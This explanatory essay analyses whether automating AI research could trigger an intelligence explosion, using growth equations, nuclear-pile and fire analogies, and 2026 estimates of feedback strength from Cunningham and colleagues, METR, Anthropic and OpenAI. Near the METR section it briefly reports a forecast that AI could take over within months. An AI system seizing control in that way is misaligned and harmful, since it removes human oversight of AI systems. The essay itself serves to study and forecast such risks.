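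Whether p is just above or just below 1 matters in the long run but makes little difference early on. A takes 7.2 units of time to grow a thousandfold at p = 0.99, 6.9 at p = 1 and 6.7 at p = 1.01. Only the curve for p = 1.01 eventually reaches infinity, but anyone living through the thousandfold rise would barely notice the difference. Similarly, the neutron levels in two piles at k = 0.9994 and k = 1.0006 take a long time to diverge.

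Bostrom's cases fit the same equation, with intelligence in place of A. Recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence gives p = 0, constant recalcitrance gives p = 1, and recalcitrance that falls in inverse proportion to intelligence gives p = 2. If recalcitrance rises only with the square root of intelligence, p is 0.5, and intelligence grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. Benthall's linear growth is therefore only one possible result of rising recalcitrance, but his conclusion still holds because no value of p below 1 gives an explosion.

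In this equation, any p above 1 also makes A infinite at a finite date, but Ord shows that this result comes from assuming that the rate of improvement is a simple power of A. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. The rate of improvement is then A × log A. Starting from 2, A passes 160 by t = 2 and a million by t = 3, but it stays finite at every date.

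### Where p comes from

So far p is just a number that someone has to assume. The economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research makes it possible to derive it from two more familiar quantities. In his model, progress follows

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed team adds the same amount to A every year, so A's percentage growth rate halves each time A doubles.

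If the number of researchers is fixed, p is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. Exponential progress then requires the number of researchers to grow exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues say that research in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, fits this pattern. In the long run, each 1 per cent of growth in research effort goes with λ/β per cent of growth in A, and this ratio is called the return to research, r.

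AI changes the model by supplying the researchers. If a computer can run a certain number of AI researchers, doubling their efficiency lets the same computer run twice as many. Writing H for the amount of computing hardware, research labour becomes L = H × A, and

dA/dt = δ(HA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δH^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

So p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential only if λ > β, or equivalently, r > 1. More hardware raises the constant in front of A, which speeds up growth but doesn't change p.

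The value of r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. Doubling A supplies twice as many researchers, but it also makes further progress harder, so keeping the same percentage growth rate takes 2^(1/r) times as many. At r = 0.5, this means four times as many, so growth slows. At r = 2, it means only about 1.4 times as many, so growth speeds up.

| λ | β | r | p | Each doubling of A takes |
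|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 41 per cent longer than the last |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | The same time as the last |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 29 per cent less time than the last |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 7 per cent less time than the last |

Progress accelerates at very different rates in the last two rows, even though r is the same. Knowing r is therefore enough to tell whether progress would accelerate, but not how sharply.

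Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this reasoning to argue that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating after AI takes over AI research, even with hardware held constant. This depends on r being above 1, which has to be measured.

Jones's model also provides a counterexample to one of Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky claimed that if difficulty increased in any regular pattern that prevented an intelligence explosion, human engineers could not have improved chips exponentially, as they did. But suppose r is 0.5 and the number of engineers grows by 10 per cent a year. Chips then improve exponentially, by about 5 per cent a year, but AI researchers on a fixed amount of hardware would slow down. The engineers' progress was exponential because their number kept growing.

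Yudkowsky knew that Intel had been increasing its research effort exponentially, but he says that computing power doubled faster than Intel's investment did. In Jones's terms, this suggests an r above 1 for chips. This supports Yudkowsky's view, although AI software could have quite different returns from chips.

### When AI does only part of the research

The derivation assumes that AI does all the research and that AI researchers are as useful as human ones. Cunningham and colleagues relax these assumptions by giving each link in the feedback loops an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. They multiply the elasticities around each loop to get its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops to get a total, which plays the role of p.

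Suppose that 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.6 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capability speeds up research by 0.5 per cent. This loop has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If β is 0.5, the direct effect of existing ideas on new ones adds another 0.5. The total is 0.8, so progress slows down unless people add more researchers or hardware. If AI then takes over more of the work and the second elasticity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the loop has a strength of 0.54 and the total is 1.04. Progress would then keep accelerating with human labour and hardware fixed, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

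AI research could therefore cross the threshold gradually, without any single breakthrough and without anyone noticing at the time. The total could also fall below 1 again if, for example, researchers ran short of computing power for experiments, because extra capability would then speed up research less. Cunningham and colleagues expect elasticities to change in this way, so acceleration at one time doesn't guarantee acceleration later. They also reject the assumption that full automation is enough for acceleration, since r could still be below 1.

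### How far r resembles k

Below the threshold, r behaves remarkably like k. Suppose AI does all the research, r is below 1, and the amount of hardware grows by 1 per cent a year. This adds 1 per cent a year to research labour, which eventually adds r per cent a year to efficiency. Better efficiency adds more labour, which adds another r² per cent, and so on. In the long run, research labour grows by

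1 + r + r² + r³ + ... = 1/(1 − r) per cent a year.

A nuclear pile below its critical threshold follows the same formula, with a small supply of source neutrons in place of steady hardware growth. At r = 0.9, feedback multiplies the effect of hardware growth by ten, and a pile at k = 0.9 multiplies its source neutrons by the same factor.

However, k multiplies the activity of the pile, while r acts on the growth rate of AI. The difference is easiest to see by writing the pile as a growth equation. If N is the number of neutrons, T is the generation time and k is close to 1, then approximately

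dN/dt = ((k − 1)/T) × N.

The exponent on N is 1 whatever the value of k, so in the earlier equation a pile always has p = 1, and changing k only changes c. This makes the comparison misleading in several ways.

The reaction in a pile with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, while AI research with r above 1 grows faster than exponentially. The strong claim about AI therefore requires faster growth than a supercritical pile produces. But hard takeoff doesn't strictly require faster-than-exponential growth. If ability doubled every week, exponential growth would be enough. Ord makes a similar point about danger. If AI made research ten times faster with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old human pace.

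The two also differ below the threshold. A pile with k below 1 loses activity until only the chains started by stray neutrons are left, whereas AI research with p below 1 keeps improving, because earlier gains aren't lost when new ideas become harder to find. In the table for p = 0.5, A has grown 36-fold by t = 10 and is still growing, though at a sixth of its original percentage rate. "Fizzle" is therefore a poor name for everything below the threshold, since slowing progress could still take AI well past human ability if it started close enough and continued for long enough.

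Finally, better AI may change its own returns. For a pile to imitate p = 1.5, k − 1 would have to double whenever the pile's activity rose fourfold. To imitate p = 0.5, k − 1 would have to halve with each fourfold rise, approaching zero without reaching it. Fermi could extrapolate from small piles partly because k changed in ways he understood, such as when his team added a layer or moved a rod. With AI, the equivalent number could drift while the process was running. Ord adds that measurements over a limited range cannot settle whether growth will eventually become singular, because that depends on returns at levels nobody has reached yet.

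### Would fire be a better comparison?

An online commenter made a related objection to Yudkowsky's comparison of multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. In a nuclear pile, the fissile material determines the multiplication factor, but a separate quantity, the number of neutrons, grows out of control. In the simplest models of self-improvement, intelligence both determines the factor and is the quantity that grows. The commenter suggested that fire is a closer match, since a fire either has enough heat to sustain itself or doesn't.

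Comparing AI to a fire solves the problem of returns that never change. Hotter fuel burns faster, which makes more heat, so a fire raises its own growth rate in a way that neutrons don't. In a standard approximation for fuel that loses no heat, the temperature y, suitably scaled, follows dy/dt = e^y. Yudkowsky arrived at the same equation when he imagined AI researchers designing the chips they run on. In his version, y is the logarithm of chip speed, so speed itself follows the growth equation with p = 2. In both cases y reaches infinity in a finite time, although a real fire runs out of fuel first and Yudkowsky did not expect real chips to follow the curve exactly.

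Fire is a worse analogy than a nuclear pile for where the threshold lies, because whether a log catches fire depends on how hot it gets. In Jones's model, the threshold depends on λ and β, and no starting value of A can make up for an r below 1. A pile is closer to this because its design determines whether k exceeds 1, and adding neutrons doesn't help. The commenter's single-variable picture is also too simple for Jones's model, which has both hardware and efficiency.

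Fire is a better analogy if returns rise with ability, as they might if AI systems become much more useful to research once they can run whole projects on their own. Self-sustaining improvement would then begin only above a certain level of ability, which is closer to what Good and Bostrom had in mind. The analogy is still imperfect because a log that fails to catch fire cools down again, whereas the gains from AI research remain even if they fall short of that level.

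Comparing takeoff to fire instead of nuclear fission doesn't make its speed any easier to predict, because self-sustaining fires can burn very fast or very slowly. A cloud of flour dust can explode in a fraction of a second, while a candle burns steadily for hours because its wick supplies the wax slowly.

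## Measurements of the feedback in AI research

Fermi could calculate k by counting neutrons. No instrument measures the feedback in AI research directly, so economists estimate its strength from data on how fast algorithms have improved, how much effort went into improving them, and how much AI now helps. The main estimate from 2026 is below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but its inputs are uncertain enough that the true value could be above it.

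### Evidence from older software

If AI did all the research and nothing else held it up, progress would accelerate if r, the return to research, were above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho as the most detailed study of r for software. According to *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, they found values of around 1.25 in several fields, including computer vision and chess programs. At that value, efficiency grows 5 per cent for every 4 per cent increase in research effort.

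The acceleration would be mild, though. By default, *GATE* sets λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, to 0.4 and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, to 0.32. These values give a growth exponent p of 1.08, so each doubling of efficiency would take only about 5 per cent less time than the one before. *GATE* also allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β, which is enough to put r well below 1.

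In their 2025 Forethought report on a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson also drew on the history of software and AI algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that human research would not accelerate by itself, so any acceleration would have to come from AI adding to the research effort.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concludes that returns may be high enough for faster-than-exponential growth but that the evidence is not conclusive. This seems right, because an estimate of 1.25 is close to the threshold and comes from fields that may not resemble the training of large language models. Chess programmers could also test their ideas on faster computers every year, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from faster hardware.

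### A condition with three parts

AI does only part of the research today, so r alone cannot settle which side of the threshold it is on. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their sum of feedback loops into a product that they can compare with data. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × uplift per point × points gained > 1.

Points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The return to research is r, with effort now including computing power for experiments as well as people. "Uplift per point" is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI gains one ECI point. "Points gained" is the rise in ability from better algorithms. Their estimate is 6.5 points each time algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 4.5 points per doubling.

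Suppose efficiency doubles and AI gains 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by a little over 15 per cent, the gains compound and effort also doubles. With a return to research of 1, doubled effort is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. The threshold above which growth speeds up is therefore an uplift of 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual uplift has been about 9 per cent per point, which gives a product of 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or roughly 0.6. When AI does all the research, this product reduces to r, so it is the closest published figure to a measured k for AI research.

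### Where the numbers come from

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. A 2024 study estimated that algorithms for training language models tripled in efficiency every year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that effort also tripled, which gives a return of 1.

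The calculation leaves out the computing power that laboratories use to run AI agents as researchers, because no laboratory publishes the amount. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Including this computing power would raise the estimated growth in research effort and lower the estimated return on that effort. The method also assumes steady progress, so it would stop working once progress began to accelerate.

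The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing the ECI scores of many models with the computing power used to train them. Cunningham and colleagues consider it the best measured of the three numbers. But it depends on the assumption that doubling the efficiency of algorithms is worth as much as doubling computing power, and there is evidence that many past improvements to algorithms worked better in larger training runs. If computing power stopped growing, better algorithms might therefore add fewer ECI points.

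The uplift per point is by far the least reliable number. The calculation starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. It assumes no uplift at that date because studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, because 1.09^16 is about 4.

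Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The nonprofit AI evaluator METR critiqued an Anthropic risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which also cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Faster engineers don't raise total research effort proportionally, because research needs computing power as well as labour. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the calculation combines one model's uplift with another's score.

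Most of these problems suggest that the true average is below 9 per cent. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research about twelve times as productive.

The uplift can also be estimated from spending, because a laboratory that divides its budget sensibly will spend a share on running AI researchers that reflects how much they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by an exponent for how well a more capable model substitutes for running more copies. They estimate the exponent at 0.15 to 0.3, using data from 2023. At 0.3, a laboratory would need to spend more than half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would not be enough. These estimates also suggest that the loop is below the threshold, but the exponent comes from combining two studies that used different tasks and old models.

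### Why the answer could change

An average over 16 points can hide a steep rise at the end. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the uplift per point is probably increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI's growing use of coding agents also suggests that the uplift is increasing, because a laboratory would be unlikely to give so much scarce computing power to agents that didn't help.

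The result also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues review estimates for leading models that range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year. The table shows the result for each estimate, still assuming research effort triples every year.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Uplift per point needed | Product with the estimated uplift of 9 per cent |
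|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18 per cent | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 per cent | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13 per cent | 0.6 |
| 6.3-fold | 1.7 | 9 per cent | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 per cent | 1.2 |

On the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress, AI research has already crossed the threshold. This row probably overstates the feedback, because laboratories whose algorithms improve tenfold a year are probably increasing their research effort more than threefold. Still, the table shows that the result depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. A product of 0.6 is a reasonable central guess, but better data could plausibly move it above 1.

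### What the laboratories count

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures, which mostly measure how much work they give to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the company used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work reached at least the level below, where AI does large pieces under close direction, but none was fully autonomous.

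Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is too large to dismiss as rating error, but the exact level could easily be wrong.

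OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour, counting eight hours of agent running time as a working day. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. Experiments per researcher had also reached a record, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too.

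OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, considering only tasks with a clear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI concludes that agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

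### Why the share of work is not the strength of the feedback

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 40 are coding. If AI does 80 per cent of the coding instantly, 68 hours remain, so the project goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Anthropic has encountered this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produced so much code that human review of it became the constraint.

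By the same arithmetic, an equal gain in AI's share of the work speeds up research more when that share is already high. If AI does a share s of the work without taking any human time, and people spend as long as before on the rest, research goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Raising the share from 1 to 26 per cent speeds up research by about a third, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the speed. A low share therefore doesn't rule out a sharp acceleration later, when little human work remains.

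Counting the hours AI agents work has a similar problem, because an agent's hour may not be as useful as a person's. If they were equally useful, 3.1 agent days for each human day would mean about four times as much research labour as humans provide alone. If an agent's day were a tenth as useful, labour would rise by only 31 per cent. Agents are also cheap enough to do work that nobody would have paid a person to do, so their share of total hours can grow without replacing much human effort.

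The strength of the feedback depends on how much more the next improvement in AI would help, so it can't be determined just by measuring how much AI helps today, even perfectly. If AI makes everyone at a laboratory ten times as productive but a better model would add nothing, the uplift per point is zero and the loop has stopped. If AI makes people at another laboratory only 20 per cent more productive but each further ECI point adds another 20 per cent, that laboratory is above the threshold, provided the other two numbers are unchanged.

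Anthropic's index allows a rough estimate of this kind. If AI-led work took no human time, the rise from 1 to 26 per cent would have increased research effort by about 34 per cent in six months. That would reach the threshold of 15 per cent per ECI point only if Claude had gained less than two points in that time, and the small update from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 alone added one. This estimate is only an illustration because it leaves out the help AI gives with work it doesn't lead, but it suggests that the feedback is much weaker than the 26 per cent figure might imply.

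### METR's review of Anthropic

Measuring the pace of progress directly avoids some of these problems. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

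The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. If so, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

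Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives them as at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

METR listed several reasons for caution, Infobae reports. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the removal on the grounds that publishing the causes of the speed-up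 could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That reason is sensible, but the removal means that outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust.

A doubled pace doesn't show that AI research has crossed the threshold. Below the threshold, feedback eventually multiplies the effect of steady growth in people and hardware by 1/(1 − the product), as with r in Jones's model. A product of 0.5 would double the pace of algorithmic progress, and 0.67 would triple it. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.6 is therefore compatible with what METR found.

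AI progress could double in speed and then hold steady if its feedback loop is below the threshold, just as the activity of Fermi's pile levelled off after each rod movement short of that point. If progress kept accelerating while staff and hardware grew no faster than before, that would be much stronger evidence than a single doubling that the loop had crossed the threshold. One year of data is too little to distinguish the two cases, especially since a loop close to the threshold takes a long time to settle.

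METR's interviews and polls hint at a stronger feedback loop. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model is less than 4.5 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5, a real doubling would put the uplift per point above the threshold. But these were informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, and a twelvefold gain for individuals is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's progress having only doubled in speed.

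The review still changed some minds. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano, the leading defender of gradual takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. He always considered an intelligence explosion very likely, so this is only a partial reversal.

### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where the threshold for sustaining itself is 1, this means a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would eventually raise the pace of progress by only 11 to 25 per cent. The bottom of METR's range is consistent with Naam's estimate, but its central estimate isn't. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is also several times higher than Naam's, although they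 agree with him that the loop is below the threshold.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's supporting arguments and some of the replies. One argument is that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. This is a good reason to doubt that full automation has arrived, but research can accelerate without it. METR had already criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI can do all of it.

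Naam also argues that AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in ability adds less speed and further progress takes exponentially more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The estimates of r above 1 already allow for this, so the objection is weaker than it looks.

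Naam's remaining argument was that progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR's review is the most direct reply, but few people can check it because it relies on unreleased models and an index that Anthropic doesn't share in full. thezvi grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Naam's claim was therefore reasonable on the public evidence.

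In a more theoretical reply, which Noahpinion quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved extremely quickly because it could practise on problems with checkable answers. He adds that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human. But with the λ of 0.4 used in *GATE*, 50 times as much research labour would make progress only about five times as fast.

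A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues tests part of Patel's argument. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, the kind of easily checked research problem he has in mind. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but had more or less stopped making progress by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The comparison uses a single agent run on one small problem, so it is weak evidence of what later models could do. It does show that returns can fall even when answers are easy to check.

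## How long one round of improvement takes

The strength of the feedback doesn't by itself determine the speed of takeoff, just as k alone doesn't determine how fast a pile's activity doubles. Both speeds also depend on generation time, which in AI research is the time from one improvement to the next one it makes possible. Ord argues in his August 2026 paper that earlier models neglected this time, and that it largely determines what kind of explosion can happen.

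### Why improvement comes in steps

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so even a tiny gain in efficiency speeds up research at once. In practice, somebody has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to the howl that builds when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps a tenth of a second long. These steps are so short that people often hear a smooth rise. In AI, a step can last months or years, so the continuous equation can be badly wrong.

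Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If it grows continuously, A reaches infinity at the end of the first year. If it grows in yearly steps, each adding A² to A, then A is only 2 at the end of the first year. It then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after five years. This is faster than any exponential, but A is finite at every date, because only a finite number of yearly rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for any rule that sets the size of the gains, as long as the rounds have a fixed length and each gain is finite.

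Ord also models continuous improvement that takes effect only after a fixed delay, which answers the possible objection that laboratories don't improve their systems in yearly jumps. In this version, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time.

### The condition for singular growth

For growth to be singular, the rounds have to get shorter, and quickly enough. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the gain in ability during it. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if and only if

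T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... grows without bound.

For ability to grow without limit in a finite time, the lengths of infinitely many rounds must add up to a finite total, and the gains from those rounds must add up to more than any finite amount. Meeting one condition by a huge margin can't make up for failing the other.

Suppose ability doubles every round and the rounds last 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. The lengths add up to 24 months, so ability reaches infinity after two years. It would do so even if each round added only one unit. But if the rounds lasted 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on (12 divided by the round number), their total length would grow without limit, and ability would stay finite at every date, however large the gains were.

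Ord uses two extreme loops to show how sharp this division is. In a "multiplying" loop, the nth round lasts 1/n years and multiplies ability by 2^A, but the loop isn't singular. An "adding" loop is singular, although its nth round, which lasts 1/n^1.01 years, adds only 1/n to ability.

However, the multiplying loop is much more alarming in practice. Ability grows from 1 to 2,048 in less than two years, and reaches a number with 620 digits three months later. The adding loop gains about 10 units in its first ten years and takes about a century to reach infinity. Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

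The theorem also applies only to the generation time, which is easy to confuse with the doubling time. A one-month round that quadruples ability has a doubling time of two weeks. If the gain per round kept growing, the doubling time would fall towards zero while every round still took a month. A shrinking doubling time is therefore evidence of faster-than-exponential growth, but not of singular growth.

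### Early models with shrinking rounds

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff made an argument in 1985 similar to Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about AI researchers on ever faster computers. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, he assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve in two years. Cheaper computers would then make it possible to run more artificial scientists, who would cut the cost even faster.

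In Solomonoff's equations, the date at which the number of scientists becomes infinite depends on spending. If a year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community at the starting price, this takes a little under five years. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that budget and about 21 with a hundredth. Spending matters surprisingly little because even a small budget buys a lot once computers are cheap enough.

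Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, and concluded only that the scientific community could probably grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the slowest improvement in computers that would still produce a singularity, where knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. In his model, computers produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Knowledge grows exponentially if that speed is proportional to what is already known, and reaches a singularity if the speed grows as the square of what is known.

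Ord's theorem explains the difference. If each round adds one unit of knowledge, rounds in the exponential case take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the total time grows without limit. In the squared case, they take roughly 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the total time approaches about 1.64. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that the growth equation reaches infinity later as the exponent gets closer to 1, at time 10 for an exponent of 1.1 and at time 100 for 1.01.

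Diminishing returns are the obvious objection. In *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hanson (1999) quotes programmer Hal Finney, who argued that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, partly because more computers would be harder to coordinate. Moravec had already conceded that new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete.

Another problem is that Solomonoff and Moravec used continuous equations, in which faster computers help researchers as soon as somebody works out how to build them. In reality, researchers have to wait for a factory to make the chips.

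### A limit on how short a round can get

Ord thinks generation times very likely can't get arbitrarily close to zero. The table shows the earlier example, with rounds of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, alongside a version in which no round can be shorter than one month.

| Round | Ability at the end | Months elapsed, no minimum | Months elapsed, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
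| 2 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | Just under 24 | 28.5 |
| 20 | About 1 million | Just under 24 | 38.5 |

If each round takes at least a month, growth settles into one doubling a month and ability never becomes infinite. But ability still reaches a thousandfold gain only four and a half months later than it would without the minimum, and then grows about 4,000-fold a year. A minimum round length therefore rules out singular growth much more easily than it rules out a hard takeoff. To prevent a hard takeoff, the shortest possible round would have to be much longer than a month, or the gain in each round much smaller than a doubling.

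If each round added a fixed amount instead of doubling ability, growth at the minimum would be linear. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible, and expects an explosion of this kind to go through four phases:

- People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
- The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
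- Ability approaches some limit and levels off.

A singular curve could fit the second phase closely and then fail in the third. Ord doesn't estimate how short the rounds could get, so his phases describe the shape of an explosion but not its speed.

### Loops from seconds to decades

AI research has many feedback loops of very different lengths. The shortest and longest times in the table come from Ord, and most of the others come from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

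| Improvement | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| Redesigning an agent's scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions | Seconds |
| Post-training, or further training of an existing model | Much less than three months |
| Training a leading model from scratch | About three months |
| Designing better chips and making enough of them | Many months, perhaps a year |
| Building new chip factories | Years |
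| Replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | Decades |

The figure for chips is rough. Factories can start making a new design within weeks but need much longer to make as many chips as already exist. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that matching the existing stock would take about a year. Developers could shorten this delay by using a larger share of new chips for their biggest training runs.

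The shortest loop may not produce the most progress. An agent could redesign its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

The longer loops also seem more likely to sustain acceleration. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50 per cent if AI automated only software research, 75 per cent if it also automated chip design, and 90 per cent if robots built the factories as well. They did not account for human obstacles such as regulation.

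Davidson and colleagues expect developers to begin with the shortest loops and move to longer ones as the gains run out. Rounds might then get longer during an explosion, whereas singular growth requires them to get shorter. AI could offset this by speeding up the longer loops, for example by finding faster ways to build factories.

### Does retraining block an explosion?

Training is the main delay in the software loop. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson list it as one of two extra obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, along with the cost of experiments. If every new generation needs a three-month training run, new generations might never arrive much more often than every three months.

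In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson starts from an estimate that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Training also has to become twice as fast, or it will hold up the whole cycle. Developers can achieve this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing, and so in half the time, rather than to train a more capable one. The pace of the whole cycle then doubles after six efficiency doublings instead of five.

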